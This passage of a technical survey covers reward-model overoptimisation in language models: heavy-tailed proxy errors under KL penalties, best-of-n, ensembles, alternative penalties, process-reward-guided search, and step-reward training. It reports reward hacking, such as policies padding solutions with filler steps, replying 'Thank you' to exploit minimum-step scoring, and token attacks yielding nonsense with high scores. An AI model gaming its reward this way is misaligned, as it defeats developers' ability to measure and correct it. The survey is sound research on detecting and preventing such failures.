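The result carries over to language models because they write one token at a time and the preference model scores only the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and are not strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed distribution far enough into the tail.

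### When a weaker penalty helps

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true score, weakening the penalty raises the true score without limit, provided that the true score has no upper bound. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp((true score + error)/β), which equals exp(true score/β) times exp(error/β). Since the true score and error are independent, the policy selects for true score exactly as it would with a perfect proxy.

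With a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite and the formula has no solution. For any policy, some other policy does better on the training objective. Training still may not find useless policies that score highly with little divergence. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once the proxy score is large, a policy gains more by making its rare outputs more extreme than by keeping its ordinary outputs good.

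Best-of-n is much less exposed to rare errors with extreme scores. It can multiply an output's probability by at most n, so raising the 10⁻⁸ output to one in a thousand takes about 100,000 draws. Those draws also shift the rest of the distribution toward higher-scoring outputs, and the total divergence is 10.5 nats, a thousand times what raising the rare output alone would require. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the tails of the errors fall like exp(−x^θ), the expected gain in proxy score from best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). At θ = 0.5 this limit is the square of log n, which grows faster than the limit for normal scores but still slowly with n.

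### Keeping everything above a threshold

The same problem can also arise when KL divergence isn't used to limit the policy. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that samples from the base policy but keeps only outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold. Suppose again that error and true score are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true score's, the average true score of the kept outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the average true score grows without limit.

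Suppose the proxy score is the sum of a true score and an independent error. Let the true score be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error exceed x with probability 1/x². Outputs with a proxy score above 10 then have an average true score of about 0.2, and those above 100 have an average of about 0.02. An error above 100 has a probability of one in 10,000, while a true score above 100 has a probability of around e^(−5,000), so a proxy score above 100 almost always comes from a large error. If the error is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, outputs with a proxy score above 10 have an average true score of 5.1.

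Independence matters as much as the tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is zero unless the true score lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest proxy scores come from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, and the average true score of the selected outputs never passes 1. (Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a mediocre output near the top of its range needs slightly less luck.)

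### The tails of real preference models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open preference models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

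Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, so the team also searched for the highest Starling score it could reach by replacing tokens. The best sequence scored only about two points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and an average gain of less than 0.03 points. A policy that produced only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would have the same divergence and gain far more.

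A later measurement supports the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 samples per prompt to estimate the highest average proxy score that any policy could reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit on a summarisation task and a safety task. It would have fallen far short in the worked example above, so these proxy scores probably had no extreme values that a policy could reach at low KL divergence, at least none that 10,000 samples could detect.

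This offers some reassurance about catastrophic failure but very little about ordinary failure. Gao and colleagues still saw true scores fall under optimisation. If their preference models were also light-tailed, the errors probably depended on quality, as when a feature that raises the score also makes the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues allow that these models, which were OpenAI's, may instead have had heavier tails. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check, because one of its scorers was also an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. Using that scorer to choose among 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy below that of the base policy for all four policies in the detailed results.

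The 2024 search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, on one model. Zhang and colleagues later used an existing method, TOMPA, to train a policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter preference model. TOMPA feeds raw token IDs to the preference model and can find strings that are nonsense to a reader but score very highly. With a KL penalty, the scores had a clearly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attack is artificial, since it bypasses ordinary text and hides the prompt from the preference model, but it shows that ordinary samples can miss extreme scores that a targeted search finds.

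### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a preference model by its average error on outputs like those in its training data. Huang and colleagues ask how well a low average error protects against errors on the outputs that optimisation selects. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true score over the base policy's outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the mean squared error over its chosen outputs is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most √n·ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1, the entire range of scores, for n = 10,000.

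Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows as fast as the bound allows, up to logarithmic factors. In these cases, the scorer's errors are on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Drawing more samples makes those outputs more likely to appear among the candidates, but it also makes a good answer more likely to appear, so some intermediate n is best. Even at that n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), which is about 0.046 when ε is 0.01.

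Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a reward model's scoring error can be arbitrarily large even when its Bradley–Terry loss is as low as it can go. The loss depends on which answer people prefer, not on how much better it is. If every rater prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, whether A is slightly or vastly better. Such an error may leave every ranking in the training data unchanged, but it still changes what a policy learns under a KL penalty, because overestimating an output's score by e points multiplies its weight by exp(e/β).

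### Bounding the scores

The simplest repair is a ceiling on the score. If no output can score above 100, an output that appears once in a thousand answers can add at most 0.1 to the average. In the power-law example, raising the average by ten points then requires moving the policy by at least 0.6 nats, as in the table's first row, instead of almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded or light-tailed score rules out the catastrophic case.

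The ceiling on scores has to apply to each output. If a developer instead puts the average score through a bounded function, a policy can bring that function close to its maximum with rare, extreme-scoring outputs while barely diverging from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues show that every near-optimal policy would then be about as good as the base policy.

Clipping can also remove information that people care about. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping also doesn't correct a proxy that ranks outcomes wrongly. This problem can occur even when scores are bounded, as they are in Gans's example, where proxy scores never exceed 0.64, and in Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-n.

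### Asking several scorers

If one preference model overrates an output by accident, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five preference models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus λ times the variance among the five

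Suppose four models give an output 1 point and the fifth gives it 11. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 1, and the variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 3 − 0.5 × 16 = −5. One faulty model can still pull the search toward this output if the search uses the mean, but not if it uses the lowest score or the penalised score.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but randomly reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They ran best-of-n up to 12,500 samples with proxies of 44 million parameters. Using the ensemble's lowest score, or its mean with a variance penalty, prevented overoptimisation and gave a final true score about 75 per cent higher than a single model did. Using the plain mean still led to overoptimisation on the noisy labels. Under PPO, ensembles alone reduced the decline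 in true score, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score.

These five models shared their pretraining and differed only in a newly added output layer and the order of the data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether sharing pretraining makes preference models too similar. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 preference models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate answers was best.

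Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. In a test on Reddit summaries, a larger preference model was used to compare summaries chosen by best-of-n with those from the unoptimised policy. The best-of-n summaries won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single scorer, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with an ensemble that had separate pretraining. However, the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the scorers. Using a separate language model as the judge revealed more overoptimisation in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

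Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that every member of an ensemble had rewarded. They found several:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8 per cent of the answers in the training comparisons.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped their numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer claims to get wrong.

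An ensemble measures disagreement well near the examples its members were trained on. Far from those examples, all the members may extrapolate the same mistaken pattern, and then neither the minimum nor the variance reveals the error. In the example above, if all five models score an output at 11, each rule returns 11. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for averages but do not test it. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one produced by the scorers' long-run average, so averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

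### Making rare outputs expensive

Another approach keeps the single scorer but changes the penalty. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs, while the KL divergence uses the average of its logarithm. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as (C − 1)/2, where C is that average ratio. In the worked example, the ratio is 100,000 for the rare output and about 1 for the rest, so C is about 101 and the divergence is 50, compared with 0.01 under KL.

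This penalty suits the problem because C limits how large the average error can be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any policy is at most ε·√C. In the worked example, the rare output gives the base policy a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ × 10,000², which is 1, so the bound is √101, or 10.05, just above the actual average error of 10. As the table showed, no comparable limit holds for KL. The inequality requires the mean squared error to be finite, and some power laws have tails too heavy for that.

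The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each base probability by

max{(proxy score − λ)/β, 0}

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. An output's weight therefore grows in proportion to its score above λ, and not exponentially. On Gans's three outputs, the best attainable true score rises slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88, and the average stays above the base policy's until β falls to 0.0014, compared with 0.008 under KL. But once β is below 0.0004, the policy produces the worst output every time. A chi-squared penalty can also be too weak.

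Huang and colleagues turned the formula into a replacement for best-of-n. Their method draws n answers and uses them to estimate λ. It then accepts each answer in turn with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. They call this pessimism because it gives less credit to high scores where the scorer is likely to be wrong. The method needs roughly as many samples as the range of scores divided by β, while doing the same for the KL formula could take exponentially many. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when the range is 1 and β is 0.05, the counts are about 20 and 485 million.

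With the right β, the method's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible for any algorithm of this kind. For any fixed β, drawing more samples cannot push its performance below a guaranteed level. Best-of-n has no such guarantee because its only setting is the number of samples, and increasing it makes both good answers and scoring errors more likely to appear.

The experimental results are more mixed. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Mistral-7B, on school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 samples.

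| Preference model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (1.4B) | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-based (2B) | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-based (3B) | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Pessimism helped greatly with the weakest scorer but lowered performance by about ten points with ArmoRM, whose high scores were mostly accurate. Many of the differences on other tasks and policies were not statistically significant. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues reported its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n. When they tuned n too, the two methods performed similarly. They suspect that theory already predicts that best-of-n will do well on tasks with only right and wrong answers.

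The same penalty can work during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) applies it by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, and proves that the new version, unlike the KL version, is robust to overoptimisation.

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider family of penalties, the Rényi divergences, which include KL at order 1 and a logarithm of the chi-squared quantity at order 2. Higher orders penalise large probability ratios more heavily. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against a small preference model, after raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This makes the tail much heavier but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so best-of-n would choose the same answers. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger preference model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from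 the base policy. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. Since the ranking was unchanged, the collapse must have come from the size of the scores.

The token attack on Skywork-Reward-V2 had similar results. With the KL penalty, the attacked model's scores kept rising, while those from a separate preference model used as a judge rose and then fell. With penalties of order 2 and 4, both sets of scores rose and levelled off. The judge scored the decoded answers without their prompts, so its scores were a poor measure of whether the answers were useful.

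In both experiments, Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 for every order. A Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so at equal β it is a stronger penalty. A larger KL coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse by keeping the policy closer to where it started, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of its shape.

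## Step-by-step search for mathematical solutions

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, researchers can get a true score for a solution without human judges or a gold model. They can also test an unfinished solution by having the policy complete it several times and checking whether any completion reaches the right answer. This lets them look for the step where a search went wrong.

In these experiments, the scorers learn from correct and incorrect solutions or from labels on individual steps, not from people's comparisons of whole outputs. The search uses them the same way it would use a preference model: it keeps whatever scores highest.

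In a step-level beam search of width eight, the policy might write 64 candidate first steps. The search keeps the eight that a step scorer rates highest and permanently discards the rest. The policy then writes eight possible next steps for each, making 64 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the eight remaining solutions are complete.

A process reward model, which scores a step's correctness, and a value model, which predicts final success, can score the same step differently. For example, multiplying out a product that the next step needs in factored form is correct but unhelpful, so the process reward model should score it highly and the value model should not.

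### Ahead with one solution, behind with thirty-two

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes many complete solutions independently. Their policies were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems at five levels of difficulty). They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution has the right answer. Coverage does not include the task of picking out the correct solution at the end.

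Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but the search generated far more text because it wrote eight candidates for every step it kept. The comparison therefore favours the search.

The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling, with DeepSeekMath as the policy. In the last two rows, the training data contained no problems of the level tested.

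| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
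| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

In every row, the search started ahead of repeated sampling but ended behind it. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-model search at only four solutions. The search generally lost by more on harder problems, although some of that trend may arise because both methods solve most easy problems, which leaves little room for a gap. Its final deficit was also larger on unfamiliar problems with both scorers, but only slightly larger with the process reward model.

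Coverage still rose as the search kept more paths, but more slowly than under repeated sampling. A second test comes closer to overoptimisation. When Yu and colleagues held the number of surviving paths at eight and generated more candidates to choose from, coverage did not improve and sometimes dropped.

The process reward model's larger losses may reflect its training data more than a general weakness of process reward models. It learned from Math-Shepherd, a public set of automatically labelled solutions that Yu and colleagues found to be noisy, with some labels missing. They did not test larger scorers or more training data, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

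### Where the right path disappears

Yu and colleagues examined why value-model searches failed, using searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They called a candidate valid if at least one of four completions for GSM8K, or sixteen for MATH, reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, depending on the policy and the problems, the search had valid candidates at some step but discarded them all. In the other failures, the policy wrote no valid candidates at some step.

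This probably overstates the share of failures caused by the scorer. Suppose all 64 candidates had the same 1 per cent chance of leading to a correct answer, so that no ranking was better than any other. With sixteen completions each, there would be a 28 per cent chance that none of the eight survivors passed the test, while at least one of the 56 discarded candidates would almost certainly pass. The step would then count as a selection failure, and this could happen at each of the many steps in a long solution.

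Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the eight highest-scoring candidates with a weighted random draw. At their highest temperature setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11 per cent more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so the scores barely affected the choice. The draw still kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top eight did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH, 11.2 on both sets of unfamiliar problems, and 1.6 on GSM8K, where the scorer was more reliable. They measured this at individual selection steps and did not report how many more problems a full search would solve.

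### Wrong scores and lost variety

A nearly random choice can beat a trained scorer partly because coverage requires only one success. If a fifth of a large pool is valid, eight random picks include at least one valid candidate about 83 per cent of the time. If the eight top-scoring candidates are all versions of one idea, they succeed or fail together, so the scorer must be right about that idea about 83 per cent of the time to match random selection.

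Policies often propose near-copies of the same step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, give the example of "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", which a search explores separately. Duplication grew steadily as they sampled more continuations of a partial solution. They also found that scores varied widely among correct solutions to the same problem, especially on hard problems.

One study tested repairs for two faults, near-duplicate solutions and noisy scores, in a search that always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution. Merging near-duplicates raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.4 to 83.6 per cent and reduced the amount of text generated by almost two thirds. Changing how the scorer was trained and averaging several scorers made the scores steadier, which raised accuracy to 84.7 per cent but saved little text. Both repairs together reached 85.2 per cent. In this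 test, duplication mainly wasted effort, and noisy scores reduced accuracy more than duplication did.

*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (Zhan, Liu and Gao, 2026) separated the two effects more directly. It studied a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in words throughout it rather than from left to right. A scorer rated half-filled solutions, and the search kept only the highest-scoring of eight at each checkpoint. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

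| How the eight candidates arose | Different answers per problem | Problems with a correct candidate | Accuracy when the step scorer chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.31 | 81.05% | 42.84% |
| Keeping only the top-scoring candidate | 1.75 | 67.30% | 65.18% |
| Resampling in proportion to score | 3.95 | 77.89% | 65.48% |

Keeping only the top candidate lost the correct answer on nearly 14 per cent of problems. Resampling, which can keep several candidates, recovered most of those answers but barely improved final accuracy, because the step scorer was poor at choosing among finished solutions. A separate scorer trained on finished solutions reached 75.13 per cent accuracy by choosing among the independent samples, using about as much computation as the guided search.

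On programming problems, the same kind of step scorer worked well for ranking finished programs, reaching 65.47 per cent, but it reached only 50.88 per cent when it guided their construction. Using the scores too early therefore lowered the result by 14.6 points. These figures come from a diffusion model, and the split between the two causes could differ in a model that writes from left to right.

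Losing variety doesn't reduce coverage if the scorer is right, since one valid path is enough. But it makes each scoring mistake more harmful, because it removes the alternatives. *PRM-BAS* (2025) therefore starts with a wide beam, while the scorer has little information, and narrows it later.

### How error grows with the number of steps

The simplest calculation treats each selection as a risk of losing every valid path. If at least one valid path survives each selection with probability 0.95, the chance that one survives 20 selections is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and the chance that one survives 100 is about 0.006. For a 0.9 chance of surviving 20 selections, the probability at each selection would need to be about 0.995.

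This assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that the steps are independent. In practice the risk seems to fall as a solution nears completion. Zhan and colleagues found that keeping only the top candidate removed every path to a correct answer 46 per cent of the time at the earliest stage they tested, 37 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent at the end. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) likewise found that process reward scores tracked success less well the further a partial solution was from its end. Its tree searches did no better than best-of-n, despite using more compute.

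Suppose each of 20 steps offers eight equally good options, and the scorer's error on each option is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The top-scoring option at each step is then the one with the largest error, which averages 1.42σ. Over 20 steps, choosing the top score each time adds up to an average overestimate of 20 × 1.42σ, or about 28σ.

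Now suppose the policy writes eight whole sequences, and the search picks the one with the highest total. Positive and negative errors within a sequence partly cancel, so its total error has a standard deviation of √20·σ, about 4.5σ. The largest of eight such errors averages 1.42 × 4.5σ, about 6σ. With H steps, false optimism grows in proportion to H when the search selects at every step, but only in proportion to √H when it selects among whole sequences.

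The 28σ of score inflation does no harm by itself, because all the options were equally good. If their true quality also varies with standard deviation σ, half of each extra point of score reflects higher true quality. Choosing step by step then gains about 20σ of true quality, compared with 4.5σ for choosing among eight whole sequences. Under these assumptions, step-by-step search is much better, even though its scores are far more inflated.

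This comparison is so favourable because it relies on assumptions that fail in mathematics. One false step can ruin nineteen good ones, so the quality of a proof is not the sum of the quality of its steps. The scorer's errors are also not independent, because a feature that misleads it at one step, such as a confident style, may mislead it at the next. Inflated totals also distort comparisons between sequences of different lengths, because the total overestimate is twice as large for 40 selected steps as for 20.

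Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse the chance that an invalid candidate outranks every valid one. They too assume independent normal noise, but add a limited systematic bias. The chance rises sharply with the number of invalid candidates. If the only valid candidate is truly better than each invalid one by 2σ, a single invalid candidate outranks it 8 per cent of the time. With seven invalid candidates, at least one outranks it 29 per cent of the time, and with 63, 62 per cent. This may be why generating more candidates helped Yu and colleagues so little when valid paths were scarce.

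A beam of width b drops a lone valid candidate only if b invalid ones outscore it at the same step, so a wider beam helps. It helps less when the invalid candidates resemble one another and share the same error. Joo and Klabjan therefore keep candidates that score well and differ from one another. This improved scorer-guided search by 17 to 35 per cent on average without retraining, and it beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings.

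Drawing more samples does not always prevent failure in a search that prunes. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) constructs a case in which the policy assigns a lower probability to the start of the best solution than to competing starts. A beam search that prunes by likelihood then fails with the same probability however many samples it draws.

### Going back after a mistake

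*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search method that, unlike beam search, can use information found after a bad choice. The paper first shows how small errors build up, using a base policy that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c. A string is acceptable if it contains no c, so a correct sampler would write a and b equally often.

Suppose a value model is accurate except that it overrates any partial string ending in the letter a by 10 per cent. A sampler that chooses each letter by its score then writes a 52.4 per cent of the time. In a string of 400 letters, it produces about 210 a's instead of 200, a shift of roughly one standard deviation. In a string of 10,000, the shift is nearly five standard deviations, and the sampler's strings hardly overlap with typical correct ones. Measured in standard deviations, the shift grows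 with the square root of the length. Every string is still acceptable, so the error reduces variety but doesn't produce wrong answers.

In a second example, the scores lag by one step. The score of a partial string reflects every choice except the latest, so it cannot guide that choice. The score after the next step shows whether the choice was good, but an ordinary sampler does not go back to change it.

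The proposed method, called VGB, is a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. At each move it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it either adds a step or deletes the last one, with these weights:

- adding a particular step: the base policy's probability of that step × the score of the longer solution
- deleting the last step: the score of the current solution

Suppose the current partial solution scores 0.2 and has two equally likely continuations. Each continuation is weighted by its probability times its score, and going back has a weight of 0.2, the current score. If the continuations score 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.2, so the walk is as likely to go forward as back. If both score 0.1, their weights add up to only 0.1, and the walk goes back two times in three. The walk therefore tends to go back when a partial solution is worse than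 its score indicated.

Errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes, but not the proportions in which it visits finished solutions in the long run. Multiplying all the weights at each partial solution by the base policy's probability of writing it makes the weight for moving down any link in the tree equal to the weight for moving back up. A walk with this property visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished solution has a single link, whose weight is the solution's base probability times its final score. If the final scores are exact, the walk therefore visits finished solutions in the right proportions.

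Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the walk needs on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithms. The H² factor is expected for a walk that goes forward and back about equally often. Because the walk may also stop at an unfinished solution, the method may need about H attempts, which brings the total to order H³. A modification reduces the total to order H². For a 20-step solution, H³ is 8,000 and H² is 400, while writing one solution straight through takes 20 steps. The number of attempts needed by repeated sampling can grow exponentially with H.

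The guarantee is much weaker for severe errors than for mild ones. Scores that are off by a factor of ten multiply the bound by 10,000, and a scorer that gives a valid path a score near zero can make the bound useless. A second theorem doesn't require exact final scores, only that the errors be moderate on average over good solutions. Its bound grows with H⁵, and it guarantees only that the walk will not make typical good solutions too rare.

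In the experiments, VGB usually matched the target distribution better than step-by-step sampling. On the three-letter task with a trained value model, its advantage grew with the length of the string. On a bracket-completion task, neither rival method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at any setting. When a language model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reproduced the correct spread of lengths more closely but scored about the same on two other measures.

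These tasks are simpler than competition mathematics, and the benefits mostly required more computation. The tested version also stopped at the first finished solution, which can bias the results and is not covered by the theory. Support for backtracking in long mathematical arguments therefore comes mainly from the theorems.

### Training a policy on the sum of its step scores

Step scores can also serve as rewards in training. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in a trajectory, so if every step receives a positive score, the policy can increase its total reward simply by writing more steps.

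In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on a reward that combined step scores with answer correctness. One solution earned a total reward of 146.42. It began with short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", each scoring above 0.9, and ended with steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The final steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but they still added to the total. The policy was less accurate than one trained on correct answers alone.

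To check the cause, they inserted nonsense into correct solutions or repeated a step, and the total reward rose. They proposed two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lower the total reward but not raise it. The other rewards the differences between neighbouring scores, which cancel when added up, so lengthening a solution no longer raises its total reward. Both made training more stable.

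In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to summing the scores of individual solution steps. Their process reward model gave higher scores to steps that discussed a problem than to steps that tried to solve it, so training on the sum taught the policy to discuss problems without solving them. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent.

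Their fix uses only the lowest step score in a solution. That score becomes the reward for that step and every step before it, while later steps get no reward.

| Output | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 0.9 each | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| The same, with twenty filler steps added | 0.9 five times, 0.2 twenty times | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding a step can never raise a solution's lowest score, so padding no longer helps, but leaving steps out can still raise it. In the experiment, training on the lowest score alone worked well until about training step 270, when the policy began to produce replies such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high scores that the process reward model gave these replies to its left-to-right processing, which prevents it from detecting that no solution will follow.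 Noise may add to the problem, since a solution with more steps is more likely to receive a low score by chance.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the training problems gave the best results. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Policy before training | Untrained | Answers only | Lowest step score only | Both, with answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
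| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The mixture did best each time, and the runs with step scores matched the accuracy of training on answers alone in about 30 per cent as many training steps. But the margins are uncertain. Almost all of the mixture's four-point gain over step scores alone in the middle row comes from one contest, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. The researchers also reported the best saved version from each run, so the results would not show any later collapse.

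Doubling the weight on step scores made even the mixture fail. The policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five steps of the first such solutions, because neither the answer check nor the process reward model penalised the repetition.

Averaging the step scores would remove the reward for length, but the policy could still raise its score by splitting correct steps. A solution with eight correct steps and two wrong ones scores 0.8. Splitting each correct step into four raises the score to 0.94 without fixing either mistake. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) instead ties each step's reward to the final result. In its experiments, ordinary process rewards rose quickly while the output became repetitive and accuracy fell. The tied rewards were less prone to this.

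### Step scorers in 2026

Researchers still build and use step scorers, but for problems with known answers they now use them mostly to supplement answer checks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) treats the usefulness of step scores as settled and examines how to add them while keeping the reliability of answer checks. Good step labels are still hard to get. Human labels are expensive, and automatic ones can still be worse than those from people or from language models acting as judges, according to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

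Some newer scorers provide a better training reward than answer checks alone. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer that explains its verdict on each step before giving an overall verdict. They used only the overall verdict as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for a policy rewarded using answer checks. A policy trained with a version of the scorer that gave no explanations reached only 44.1 per cent. The scorer was larger than the policy and had learned from the judgements of a still larger model, so it may have passed on knowledge that an answer key lacks.

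Beam search also remains a common test for new scorers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained with a new method beat a value model by 4.9 per cent on both sets of problems when the search kept four paths and generated twelve continuations of each.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), finds that search helps most where the finished result can be reliably tested, as with numerical answers or programs that must pass tests. Studies in these areas routinely report gains of 10 to 40 per cent over writing a single answer. More search can lower accuracy when the scorer is weak, and it usually brings little improvement on open-ended writing tasks that lack a reliable test.

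## Atari and Go: what happens when the scorer is corrected during the search

Go programs also search against a learned scorer, but they play better when they search more. A Go program's scorer keeps learning from the results of real games, while the scorers in most of the experiments above stayed fixed as the search exploited them. Two early experiments with Atari games tested how much this difference matters for a preference model.

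### Fresh and stale comparisons in Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play seven Atari games without showing them the game score. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the one in which better things happened. The preference model assigned a reward to every moment of play, and a clip's total reward served as its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. New clips kept coming from the policy's latest play, so the comparisons continued to cover its current behaviour as it changed.

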